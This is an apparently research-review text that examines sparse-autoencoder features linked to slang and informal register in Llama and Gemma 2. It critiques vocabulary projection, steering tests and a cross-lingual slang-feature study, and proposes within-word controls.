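Its decoder then rebuilds the residual stream:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

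Here x is the residual stream at one token, eᵢ is the encoder direction of feature i, and bᵢ is a constant. The function σ sets negative values to zero, and in some versions small positive values too, so a feature's activation is never negative. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's decoder direction, dᵢ, and adds the results to a constant vector, c. The size of the dictionary, m, is the number of features.

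During training, the autoencoder adjusts its directions and constants to minimise:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × S(f)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt residual stream. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the number or size of the activations (a common choice for S is their sum). A larger λ means fewer active features but more error. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at every token, and none would need a clear meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) lists an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B that has 16,384 features and uses an average of 43 per token.

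A feature's encoder direction corresponds to a neuron's input weights, and its decoder direction corresponds to the neuron's output weights. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few features, but it does not require the text that activates a feature to have anything obvious in common with the words the feature promotes.

### Four Llama features with informal labels

Neuronpedia has entries for four Llama features whose labels mention informal language:

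| Feature | Model and layer | Label | Some of the most promoted tokens | Highest and lowest scores | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| 43246 | Llama 3 8B Instruct, 25 | terms related to languages and informal communication | "informal", "collo", "slang", "contraction" | 0.26, −0.15 | 0.050% |
| 26856 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 11 | informal conversational writing | "KeyboardInterrupt", "_entropy", "reich" | 0.07, −0.07 | 0.054% |
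| 25148 | Llama 3.1 8B base, 20 | informal phrases and expressions | "folks", "guys", "ladies", "gentlemen" | 0.65, −0.15 | 0.271% |
| 5637 | Llama 3.1 8B base, 15 | informal references or identifiers | "Angelo", "akis", "shaw", "Tactics" | 0.17, −0.16 | 0.000% |

Density is the share of tokens on which a feature fires. The promoted tokens come from vocabulary projection, which resembles Elhage and colleagues' check of a neuron's output weights. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the calculation as:

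token scores = W × LayerNorm(dᵢ)

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies after its last layer, and W is the matrix that turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A token scores highly if its row of W points in nearly the same direction as the feature's decoder vector.

Llama's vocabulary is so large that even a meaningless direction will promote some tokens and suppress others by chance. We would expect its highest and lowest scores to be about the same size. Features 26856 and 5637 fit this pattern, so their lists are probably noise. The highest score for feature 25148 is more than four times the size of its lowest, and its tokens clearly belong together. Feature 43246 falls in between, but its tokens also share a theme.

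That theme is talk about language. Neuronpedia lists "informal" first for feature 43246, and several of the other tokens begin related words, such as "collo" for "colloquial" and "nick" for "nickname". "Affection", also on the list, could begin "affectionately". These words suit sentences that mention an informal name in an encyclopedic style, such as "The bridge, known informally as the Coathanger, opened in 1932."

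Feature 25148 promotes words for addressing or referring to a group, including the casual "folks" and "guys" and the formal "ladies" and "gentlemen". The label GPT-4o-mini wrote for it on Neuronpedia therefore seems too broad. A simple test would be to compare the feature's activations on "Ladies and gentlemen, please take your seats" and "gonna be late, sorry". If the feature responds to forms of address, it should fire only on the first.

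Neuronpedia also labels feature 26856 as firing in reader comments but not in the post above them. If that is right, the feature responds to genre. Testing it on a formal comment, such as "I respectfully disagree with the author's second point," and on a casual text message could show which label fits better.

Very little evidence supports the label for feature 5637. Neuronpedia lists 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each for the feature, or about 3.1 million tokens. If the feature's density was measured on this text, a density that rounds to 0.000% means it fired on at most 15 tokens.

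Density also limits how well any of these features could track informal register. Suppose that 5% of the tokens in a body of text are in casual passages (an invented figure). A feature with a density of 0.271% could fire on at most about 5% of those tokens (0.271/5), even if it never fired anywhere else. For features 43246 and 26856, the limit is about 1%. None of the four can stay active through casual passages the way the French neuron stays active through French text, but they could still fire once or twice in each passage, on particularly informative words.

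### What vocabulary projection can miss

Vocabulary projection maps a feature's decoder direction straight to the final scores, skipping the layers in between. Llama has 20 more layers after layer 11, and any of them could use the feature's output differently. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the method works worst in early layers and gradually improves in later ones. A meaningless list for feature 26856 is therefore only weak evidence that the feature has no effect.

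The method is also limited to what the vocabulary can express. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give position in a text as an example of a property that may not show up in a list of words. Informal register could also be missed, because a feature might make thousands of casual words, lowercase letters and missing full stops slightly more likely without raising any single token into the top ten.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two kinds of feature description, one based on vocabulary projection and the other on the excerpts that activate the feature most strongly. In one test, they amplified the described feature and two random features separately, then asked a language model which of the three sets of output matched the description. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, the projection descriptions led to the right set 56.5% of the time and the excerpt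 descriptions 49.2%.

Descriptions based on excerpts predicted what makes a unit fire better than those based on projection. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, sentences written to fit an excerpt-based description activated the neuron more than neutral sentences did in 85.6% of cases, compared with 71.2% for projection-based descriptions. Descriptions that used both kinds of evidence usually did best.

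Either description of a feature, based on the text it fires on or the words it promotes, can be incomplete. One feature fired on text about business competition and promoted words about war, which together suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues read both descriptions for 100 Gemma features that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features and covered different aspects that made sense together for 23. For another 23, the promoted words suggested a broader concept than the excerpts did. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection.

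Projection may even help with a feature such as 5637. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that had never fired on Neuronpedia's text and built prompts from the tokens each feature most promoted or suppressed. These prompts, along with some written by a language model, activated 62% of the residual-stream features. Most of the successful prompts contained just one of those tokens after the beginning-of-text marker, so they show that a feature can fire but reveal little about its normal role.

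### Using casual language and mentioning it

The word "informal" in a feature's label can refer to using casual language or to mentioning it, a distinction that matters for feature 43246. People use casual language when they write "nah, I'm good", and they mention it when they write that "nah" is an informal word for "no". Dictionaries and court judgments mention a lot of slang in formal prose, while a text message can be casual throughout without mentioning any.

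Mentioning can itself take two forms, because a writer can quote a slang word or describe the style of a text without quoting anything. These sentences separate the possibilities:

| Sentence | Casual style | Quoted slang | Terms for register |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nah we're gonna head home, it's so quiet here" | yes | no | no |
| "The defendant referred to the cannabis as 'weed'." | no | yes | no |
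| "The letter has an informal tone and several contractions." | no | no | yes |
| "my mum just said 'yeet' and i can't cope" | yes | yes | no |
| "lol he says contractions are too informal for an essay" | yes | no | yes |
| "The committee approved the budget on Tuesday." | no | no | no |

A feature for informal register should fire on all three casual sentences and on none of the others. Judging by its promoted words, feature 43246 is more likely to fire on the two sentences with terms for register, one of which is formal. This is an inference from the label and ten tokens, and Neuronpedia lists no known activations for this feature to confirm it.

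Because 43246 is in a late layer, it may help predict a word that describes register instead of responding to one already in the text. It could then fire at the end of "The word 'gonna' is an", where "informal" is a likely next word, and be silent after "informal" has appeared. A test should therefore include unfinished sentences.

Steering would test how feature 43246 affects the output. If it represents casual style, turning it up while the model describes a weekend should produce something like "dude it was so good". If it represents talk about language, the model might start explaining that "weekend" has several informal synonyms. An automatic formality score could rate that explanation as formal, and someone relying on the score could conclude that the feature does nothing, even though the output has clearly changed. Some Gemma features with informal labels do promote casual words, such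 as "dudes" and "vibes".

### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature two scores. For the input score, they took the token that activated the feature most in each of up to 100 sentences, then calculated the share of these tokens that were also among the 20 tokens the feature most promotes. For the output score, they strongly amplified the feature after the words "In my experience," and measured how much the highest-ranked of those 20 promoted tokens gained in probability and rank.

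Of 100 features tested from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and almost no effect on the output, while those in the last third showed the reverse. If Llama is similar, features 26856 and 5637, which are both in its first half, should have little direct effect on word choice, and feature 43246 should have more.

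One Gemma feature in layer 8 fired strongly on "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. When Arad and colleagues turned it up very high, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if each word had followed "primary". Another feature, in layer 22, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. It promoted "hair", and with moderate steering the model wrote fluently about a girl with messy hair.

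Discarding features with low output scores made steering more effective, raising the average number of promoted tokens in a generated text from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. This measure only counts promoted tokens, so feature 43246 could score well by making the model repeat "slang" and "informal" without writing casually. Output scores help find features that change the text, but a researcher interested in register still has to measure the style of the result.

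### The same feature at different strengths

Even a steering test can be misleading if it uses only one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, point out that researchers usually label a feature from the contexts that activate it most, then steer with that feature alone at one typical strength. They instead steered with one feature, several at once or a random direction, and varied the strength of each in both directions.

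One study examined the narrow vocabulary that three small chat models used when asked questions such as "What fascinates you?" For each model, the researchers compared answers to 20 such questions with answers to 20 practical requests, such as requests for recipes, and ranked features by how well they distinguished the two sets. These features did not concern slang. The researchers then steered the model by adding c × d to the residual stream, where d is a feature's decoder direction rescaled to length 1.

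In Qwen3-1.7B, feature 26221 had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it fired on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered it while asking the model eight questions about itself, with 12 answers to each question at each strength:

| Strength (c) | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answers with a disclaimer (%) | 3.1 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 34.4 | 0 |
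| Variety of words, relative to c = 0 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

Steering the feature at +500 produced far fewer disclaimers, though it should have produced at least as many if the label described the feature's effect. The model instead wrote about being "deep in contemplation and introspection". But only 12 of the 96 answers passed a quality check for repeated phrases and limited vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering.

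The result for Gemma 2 2B is cleaner. Its feature 3997 had a similar label, and at a strength of −200 the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%. The share written mainly as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, as in "We could say we'd go with the concept of 'generative AI'". The text was almost as varied as before. The drop in disclaimers fits the label, since the feature was turned down, but the label doesn't cover the switch to "we", so it is more incomplete than wrong.

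Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also turned down three Qwen features together, and some recipes came out as templates filled with invented codes. These codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers. They appeared in 6 of 2,400 answers when the researchers steered with random directions that distorted the residual stream by about the same amount, and in none of 360 answers when they turned down five other sets of three features. The damage therefore depended on which features they changed as well as on the size of the change.

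For Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage of combining features was less clear. Turning down three features together damaged 20.8% of answers to practical requests, while turning down one of them at the same strength damaged none. Turning down the single feature more strongly, to produce a similar distortion, damaged 12.5%. With only 24 answers per sample, the difference between 20.8% and 12.5% could be due to chance. Changing random directions instead damaged none.

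The study does not show how often labels fail. A screen of 50 Qwen features flagged one new candidate, which turned out to be producing repetitive text. The labels were based on answers to the researchers' own prompts, and labels based on a broader range of text might have fitted better.

The usual automatic check for broken text looks for very short answers, long runs of one character, and the same word six or more times in a row. It flagged none of the Qwen answers at +500, even though their vocabulary was less than half as varied as normal. A study that steered a model toward slang and relied only on this check could therefore count damaged text as casual.

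### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers who label features or test them by steering assume that the feature is a sensible unit to study. Leask and colleagues question this because autoencoders of different sizes divide the same information differently. In their example of coloured shapes, a small autoencoder might have three features for colours and three for shapes, while a larger one has nine features for combinations such as "blue square".

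The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations. Suppose a casual message about football activates a "casual" feature at 3 and a "football" feature at 4, and their decoder directions are at right angles and have length 1. By Pythagoras' theorem, a single "casual football" feature could rebuild the same vector with an activation of 5. This lowers the penalty because the activations now sum to 5 instead of 7. A large autoencoder may therefore have features for casual football chat and casual film reviews but none for casual style in general.

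Leask and colleagues tested this idea by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 autoencoder with 49,152 features. Many features broke down into meaningful parts. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, had parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

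Small dictionaries, by contrast, can miss information. When Leask and colleagues added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, some of those features made the rebuilt residual stream more accurate, which means the smaller autoencoder had missed the information they carried. The researchers concluded that no size is correct for every purpose and recommended trying several. For informal register, this would mean checking whether smaller dictionaries have features like 25148 or a general casual feature in their place.

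A general feature can also fail to fire on some of the words it would be expected to cover. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, found a feature for female words that fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a larger dictionary, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", because that name had its own feature. Similarly, a feature for casual writing could fail to fire on "lol" if "lol" had its own feature. Someone who tested the casual-writing feature on "lol" alone would then wrongly conclude that it had nothing to do with register.

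Bussmann and colleagues argue that a change in training can reduce these problems. They arrange the features in a fixed order and train several nested dictionaries at once, each made up of the first features in the list:

loss = sum over dictionary sizes of ‖x − x̂(first k features)‖²

A limit on the number of active features keeps the dictionary sparse. Because the first few hundred features have to rebuild the residual stream by themselves, they tend to represent general properties, and later features can add detail without replacing them. On Gemma 2 2B, this Matryoshka method produced fewer gaps and fewer combined features, but rebuilt the residual stream slightly less accurately. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds on the method but notes that the method does not fully solve these problems.

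Another option is to steer with several related features at once. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing features only by how strongly their activations correlate with a behaviour is not the best way to steer. Adding features whose directions are similar to the direction of a probe may work better, because they can be fragments of the same property.

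Groups of features may also be more reliable than single ones when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random starting point. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that changed between runs had little individual effect and responded mostly to rare surface forms, but together covered much the same directions each time. A feature for one slang spelling could well be unstable in this way, so a researcher who finds one should check whether it reappears in a second autoencoder.

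## Slang and literal uses of the same word in Gemma 2

The labels on the four Llama features came from automatic descriptions. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) instead started by comparing slang and literal uses of the same words, looking for features that activate mainly on the slang uses. A feature that simply detects the word "fire", for example, should activate in both "that movie was fire" and "there was a fire in London". The paper appeared in March 2026, and EMNLP, a conference on language processing, has since accepted it.

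A study of Gemma 2 9B-IT, a chat model from Google, found no single feature that detects slang, but it found a small group of features that responds to slang in English, Hebrew and Russian. It concludes that the model represents informal register as an abstract property that doesn't depend on the language. There is good evidence that the three languages share features, but it is less clear that these features represent register, because the slang and literal uses also differ in which words are most common, what the words mean and how much feeling they express.

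### Collecting both senses

The dataset has 8,621 instances of double-sense words, covering 130 different words in English, 18 in Hebrew and 15 in Russian. The researchers listed the words by hand, then searched existing text for sentences containing them. The English sentences came from the web and from the film subtitles that Sun and colleagues had collected, the Hebrew ones from public datasets, and the Russian ones from the social network VKontakte and the messaging service Telegram. People wrote all the sentences, so the dataset avoids the unusually cheerful slang that Wu and Sun found in GPT-4o's output.

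A language model then checked how each sentence used the word, and the researchers kept a slang example only if the model confirmed it. The models that Sun and colleagues tested tended to miss familiar slang. If this model did too, the dataset would have too little everyday slang, and some slang sentences might be among the literal examples.

Most of the literal sentences came from the same sources as the slang ones, so a feature can't score well just by distinguishing social media from news. The sources don't fully match in English, where some of the slang came from the web but all the literal sentences came from subtitles. A feature that fires on web text could therefore score a few points higher.

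Matching the sources also makes it harder to detect informal register as a whole. Subtitles and Telegram messages are mostly casual, so many literal uses occur in casual text too, as in "yo come quick, there's a fire". A feature that stays active throughout casual passages, as the French neuron does in French text, would fire on both the slang and the literal uses, so comparing them would not reveal it. The dataset is therefore better suited to finding features that respond to a slang use of a word. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured informal register mainly through slang.

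### Scoring 131,072 features

The features came from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), an open collection of sparse autoencoders. Kialy and colleagues used two dictionaries of 131,072 features each, one for layer 9 and one for layer 20. They could study only layers that already had a trained autoencoder.

They recorded which features fired at the double-sense word itself, then gave each feature a score in each language:

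score = share of slang tokens on which it fires − share of literal tokens on which it fires

Feature 35440 in layer 20 fired on 59.9% of the English slang tokens and 7.8% of the literal ones. Its score is the difference, 52.1 percentage points. A perfect slang detector would score 100, and a feature that fired equally often on both would score 0.

The next table gives the rates for features 35440 and 93521, both among the ten highest-scoring features at layer 20 in every language. The rates come from an earlier version of the paper, which used 10,653 instances.

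| Feature | Language | Slang tokens (%) | Literal tokens (%) | Score (rounded) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 35440 | English | 59.9 | 7.8 | 52 |
| 35440 | Hebrew | 24.0 | 2.8 | 21 |
| 35440 | Russian | 28.7 | 1.3 | 27 |
| 93521 | English | 40.7 | 1.0 | 40 |
| 93521 | Hebrew | 13.3 | 0.3 | 13 |
| 93521 | Russian | 43.0 | 1.0 | 42 |

The score ignores how strongly a feature fires. A feature with an activation of 20 on every slang token and 0.1 on every literal token would score 0, although it would distinguish the two perfectly.

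Even an ideal feature couldn't score 100 on this test, because Gemma processes text from left to right. In "sick trick, bro", "sick" comes first, so the activation at that token can't reflect the later words that show it is slang. An activation recorded later in the sentence, or on a repeat of the word after the sentence, could reflect that context.

### No single slang feature

Feature 35440 misses about 40% of the English slang and roughly three quarters of the Hebrew and Russian slang. Some features fire on more of the slang but also on many literal uses. Feature 74327, for example, fires on 71.1% of the Hebrew slang tokens and 56.5% of the literal ones.

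Feature 93521 has the opposite weakness, with a precision of 0.966 but a recall of only 0.240. Its F1 score is 0.384.

A rule that labeled every token as slang would do better. The data has 12,953 tokens, presumably because Gemma splits some words into several tokens, and 5,256 of them are slang. The rule would therefore have a precision of about 0.41, a recall of 1, and an F1 of about 0.58.

This comparison understates how useful feature 93521 is. Its precision and recall imply that it fired on about 1,260 slang tokens and only about 45 of the 7,697 literal ones. Its firing rate is about 40 times higher on slang, whereas a rule that calls everything slang can't distinguish the two uses. The feature's F1 is low because it misses three quarters of the slang. If Gemma recognises slang more reliably than this, it must also use other features or a direction that no single feature captures.

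### Features shared by three languages

To find features that respond to slang in all three languages, the researchers took the 100 highest-scoring features in each language. They call the features on all three lists the cross-linguistic core, which has 9 features at layer 9 and 10 at layer 20. At least 90% of the features on each list are therefore outside the core, although some are on two lists.

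We might try to estimate how many features would be on all three lists by chance by treating each list as a random draw from the dictionary:

131,072 × (100/131,072)³ ≈ 0.00006

This estimate, by which even one shared feature would be remarkable, is far too low because it assumes that every feature is equally likely to be on a list. In a layer-20 dictionary of this size on Neuronpedia, an average token activates about 81 features, or 0.06% of the total. Most features probably never fire on the words in the dataset, so they score 0 and have little chance of reaching the top 100.

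Features that fire often also have larger differences by chance. If a feature fires on a share p of all tokens, and there are S slang and L literal tokens, the typical size of a chance difference is:

√[p(1 − p)(1/S + 1/L)]

With 1,000 slang and 1,900 literal tokens, this is about 2 points for a feature that fires on half of them and 0.4 points for one that fires on 1%. So if the labels had nothing to do with slang, the top 100 would mostly be features that fire often. Many of the same features probably fire often in all three languages, so the lists would overlap.

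Kialy and colleagues allowed for this with a permutation test, which shuffles the slang and literal labels and repeats the selection. In 10,000 shuffles, the lists shared an average of 0.74 features and never more than 7. Random lists would have the same average overlap if they were drawn from about 1,160 features instead of 131,072. The real lists share 9 or 10 features, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

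The core features also have somewhat similar decoder directions, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity within the core was 4.3 times the reference value at layer 9 and 7.8 times at layer 20. The researchers describe the core as a coherent subspace that becomes sharper in deeper layers.

Despite these large ratios, the slang features share only a small common component and point in mostly different directions. In the earlier version of the paper, the average similarity among 18 slang features at layer 20 was 0.069, which corresponds to an angle of about 86 degrees. That was 44.6 times the reference value only because the reference was about 0.002. A ratio to a number so close to zero can change greatly with the choice of reference.

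Vocabulary projection shows that the common component is related to casual language. The tokens that feature 35440 most promotes include "dudes", "guys", "homie" and "dope", and those for feature 93521 include "vibes", "swag", "dope" and "awesome". Llama's feature 43246, by contrast, promotes terms for describing language. The Gemma tokens are in English even though both features also respond to Hebrew and Russian slang. Kialy and colleagues attribute this to an English bias in the matrix that turns the model's final state into token scores.

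The lists also fit narrower explanations than informal register. The list for feature 35440 includes "rappers" and "streetwear", which are neutral words for subjects connected with hip-hop. "Homie" and "dope" have roots in African American Vernacular English. The feature might respond to a style of speech associated with one culture, which has influenced slang in many languages.

Even so, the features in the core can't just be detecting the letters of a particular English word, because English, Hebrew and Russian use different alphabets. A feature that responds to slang in all three must be detecting something more abstract than spelling, such as a meaning, a feeling or a register.

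### How a word detector can score well

Every word in the dataset has both slang and literal uses, but the proportion of slang uses differs from word to word. The score pools all the words in a language, so a feature that only detects a word used mostly as slang will also score well. The comparison would control for vocabulary if each word had the same proportion of slang uses.

Suppose that "fire" has 90 slang uses and 10 literal ones, while "bread", which is also slang for money, has 10 slang uses and 90 literal ones. (The counts are invented.) The table compares a feature that always fires on the word "fire" with one that fires on 60% of slang uses and 10% of literal uses, whatever the word:

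| Feature | Slang "fire" (90) | Slang "bread" (10) | Literal "fire" (10) | Literal "bread" (90) | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detects the word "fire" | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Responds to slang uses | 54 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 50 |

The word detector activates on 90 of the 100 slang uses and 10 of the 100 literal ones, so its score, the difference between the two rates, is 0.8. It ranks well above the feature that responds to slang, even though it doesn't distinguish a slang "fire" from a literal one.

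This is a real concern for the Hebrew data, where five words supply 78.5% of the slang instances. They average 15.7% each, so at least one word must supply that much or more. If a word supplied 15.7% of the slang instances and 2% of the literal ones (the 2% is an invented figure), a detector for that word would score about 13.7 points. That score would have ranked fourth for Hebrew at layer 20 in the earlier version of the paper, just above feature 93521.

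The English data is much harder to explain this way. It has 130 words, and the earlier version had only 968 English slang sentences, or about seven per word. A feature that fires on 59.9% of the slang tokens must respond to many different words. It could still detect a group of words that are usually slang. To produce feature 35440's rates, about 80% of that group's uses would have to be slang, compared with 34% for the English data as a whole. Feature 93521 would require about 95%. Counts for each word would show whether the dataset contains such groups.

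The Hebrew and Russian lists also share some vocabulary, including the words for fire and bomb, which can mean "excellent" in either language. A model trained on many languages could have a feature for the idea of fire that responds to the word in all of them. If the word is usually slang in both datasets, this feature would score well in Hebrew and Russian without responding to slang as such. To join the core, it would also have to score well in English, which is difficult for a feature that responds to only one of 130 words. Shared vocabulary therefore explains the features common to Hebrew and Russian better than it explains the whole core.

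The permutation test can't rule out word detectors. Shuffling all the labels in a language gives "fire" and "bread" roughly the same proportion of slang, so a detector for "fire" scores close to 0 in the shuffled data. Its score of 80 in the real data would then look highly significant. The test shows that the features are related to the slang labels, but the relationship could come from the words themselves.

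### Evidence from features for reasoning

Similar problems affected a study that used the same general approach to look for reasoning features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared feature activations on worked solutions and on general web text. They took the 100 features with the largest differences in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. To see what these features responded to, they took a few of the words or phrases that most activated each one and inserted them into the web text.

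Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active after this change. The researchers then used another language model to look for counterexamples to 248 of the remaining features. It wrote text that activated the features but contained no reasoning, and it paraphrased the reasoning so that they no longer fired. None of the 248 met the study's criteria for a reasoning feature.

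Ma and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty is partly responsible. Reasoning can take many forms, but it often comes with a few recurring words, such as "wait". Suppose the model's internal state has a component of size 3 for "wait" and another of total size 3 for the reasoning, spread over 100 directions with a typical value of 0.3 in each. In their simplified model, a sparsity penalty with λ = 1 reduces the size of every value by 0.5 and sets values smaller than 0.5 to zero. The component for "wait" falls from 3 to 2.5, while about 90% of the values for reasoning become zero.

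Informal register also takes many forms, so it may be much harder for an autoencoder to represent with one feature than a few common words such as "dude". This is only a plausible reason to expect word detectors among the slang features, because Ma and colleagues describe their mathematics as motivation for the experiments, not as a model of how autoencoders are trained in practice.

The slang study uses a better comparison than the reasoning study. Its slang and literal sentences contain the same target words and mostly come from the same sources, whereas the worked solutions and web text in the reasoning study differ in almost every way. An insertion test would also need a different interpretation for slang, because adding "gonna" to a letter makes it slightly less formal, while adding "therefore" to a recipe doesn't make it an argument.

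A more informative test would add casual words before a literal use, changing "There was a fire" to "yo bro there was a fire". The meaning of "fire" stays the same, so a feature that activates on that word must be responding to the casual context. If the feature stays inactive, it may be responding to the slang meaning.

### Slang and strong feelings

People often use words with both slang and literal senses to praise or criticise something. As slang, "fire", "sick" and "bomb" usually express enthusiasm. Their literal uses can also be emotional, especially in films, but don't have to be. A feature that responds to enthusiasm could therefore activate more often on slang uses, even in a dataset with equal numbers of slang and literal uses of each word.

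Feature 88782 fires on 21.2% of the Russian slang tokens and 0.6% of the literal ones, and it is also among the ten highest-scoring features in English. It promotes the words "awesome", "amazing", "terrific" and "gorgeous". All four express praise, and the last two are acceptable in fairly formal writing, so "strong praise" seems to describe the list as well as "informal register" does.

Features for feelings do seem to exist in this model. Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, describe sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B-IT and Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct that promote the vocabulary of a particular emotion. They place these in a different class from features for first-person writing. If emotion and style have separate features, a researcher should be able to distinguish them with sentences that vary each one independently:

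| | Slang use | Literal use |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feeling | "Oh my god, that movie was fire!" | "Oh my god, the house is on fire!" |
| Little feeling | "The ticket cost twenty bucks." | "The herd has ten does and twenty bucks." |

A feature for slang should activate on the last word of both sentences in the first column, and a feature for strong feeling on the last word of both sentences in the top row. A feature for enthusiasm would activate only on the movie sentence. To identify it, the researcher could add a sentence of formal praise, such as "The orchestra gave a magnificent performance!"

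Kialy and colleagues could run part of this test on their existing data by rating how emotional each sentence is, then comparing slang and literal uses in sentences that have the same rating. Emotionally neutral slang such as "bucks" would be especially useful, because enthusiasm can't explain why a feature responds to it.

### Comparing uses of one word

The most direct way to rule out word detectors is to score each word separately and then average the scores. In the earlier example, the detector for "fire" would activate on all 90 slang uses and all 10 literal ones, so it would score 100 − 100 = 0 for that word. It would also score 0 for "bread". The feature that responds to slang would score 50 for both words.

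Kialy and colleagues don't report an analysis of this kind. It would need no new data, because the pooled score divides exactly into two parts:

pooled score = Σ m(a − b) + Σ (s − l)(a + b)/2

The sums run over all words. For each word, s is its share of all slang tokens, l is its share of all literal tokens, and m is the average of the two. The feature fires on a fraction a of the word's slang uses and a fraction b of its literal uses. The left-hand sum measures how well the feature distinguishes uses of the same word, and the right-hand sum measures how much it gains from firing on words that are mostly slang.

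Suppose a feature fires on 80% of slang uses and 40% of literal uses of "fire", and on 20% of slang uses and 5% of literal uses of "bread". With the same invented counts as before, its pooled score is 65.5 points, of which 27.5 come from differences within each word and 38 from the choice of words. The feature does respond to slang uses, but less than half of its score is evidence of that.

Shuffling the labels separately for each word would give a better permutation test. "Fire" would then have 90 slang and 10 literal uses in every shuffle, and a detector for "fire" would score 80 each time, so its real score of 80 would no longer look unusual. If the core were still larger than in nearly all the shuffles, detectors for words used mostly as slang couldn't explain its size.

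The researchers could also select features using half of the words and score them on the other half. A feature for slang should still respond to words that weren't used to select it. This would be easier in English than in Hebrew or Russian, where there are only 18 and 15 words to split. Some words may also have too few literal uses for a reliable score.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, offer a way to compare uses of the same word. They assembled 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a target word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, as with "space" in "walked in outer space" and "the space between his teeth". They checked whether the most active feature at the target word was the same in both sentences. Ideally, the feature would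 differ exactly when the meaning does.

Minegishi and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2 Small and found that features could separate the meanings of a word. For "space" in the astronaut sentence, the most active feature promoted words such as "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", while in the sentence about teeth it promoted "Layout" and "occupied". Different meanings were more likely to have different top features from about the sixth of the model's 12 layers. This roughly fits the clearer clustering at layer 20 of Gemma, but it is weak evidence by itself because, as they point out, an autoencoder that activated features at random would almost always give different top features.

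These results also show the limits of a within-word score. The two meanings of "space" do not differ in register, yet they activate different features. So a feature that fires on slang "fire" but not on literal "fire" may represent the meaning "excellent" rather than informal register. Kialy and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate register from meaning, since a word's meaning also changes when it is used as slang. They rely partly on steering to argue that the features represent something broader.

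Additional sentences can separate the two more fully than a comparison of slang and literal uses can. The table shows where three possible features should fire, at "fire" or "excellent":

| Sentence | Meaning "excellent" | Slang use | Informal register |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bro that movie was fire" | yes | yes | yes |
| "The critics considered the film excellent." | yes | no | no |
| "yo come quick, there's a fire" | no | no | yes |
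| "The judge asked why the witness had called the film 'fire'." | yes | yes | no |
| "The inspector found the cause of the fire." | no | no | no |

The existing data could help show whether feature 35440 responds to informal register as well as to slang. The feature fires on 7.8% of the literal English uses, which the score counts as errors. If those uses are mostly in the most casual sentences, the feature is probably responding to both. If they are spread evenly over casual and formal sentences, or are concentrated in a few words, register is a less likely explanation.

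## Steering Gemma 2 toward casual language in nine languages

The slang features in Gemma 2 respond to slang in three languages, but their activations alone don't show whether they represent register or something close to it. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, therefore added the features to the model's residual stream while it was writing. The text became less formal in all nine languages they tested, including six they had not used to choose the features. This is good evidence that the features influence how Gemma writes, but weaker evidence that they influence register in particular, because most of the prompts invite an opinion and casual opinions are often enthusiastic.

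### Combining ten features into one direction

The main experiment used the ten layer-20 features that scored highly in English, Hebrew and Russian. Kialy and colleagues averaged the features' decoder directions and scaled the result to length 1:

m = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀) / 10

v = m / ‖m‖

They then added c × v to the residual stream at every token the model generated. The strength, c, was −150, −100, −50, 0, 50 or 100. Positive values should make the text more casual, and negative values more formal.

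Because the ten features point in mostly different directions, v is not very close to any of them. The average cosine similarity between two of the features is 0.152. If each decoder direction has length 1, the average similarity between v and the features is:

√[(1 + 9 × 0.152) / 10] ≈ 0.49

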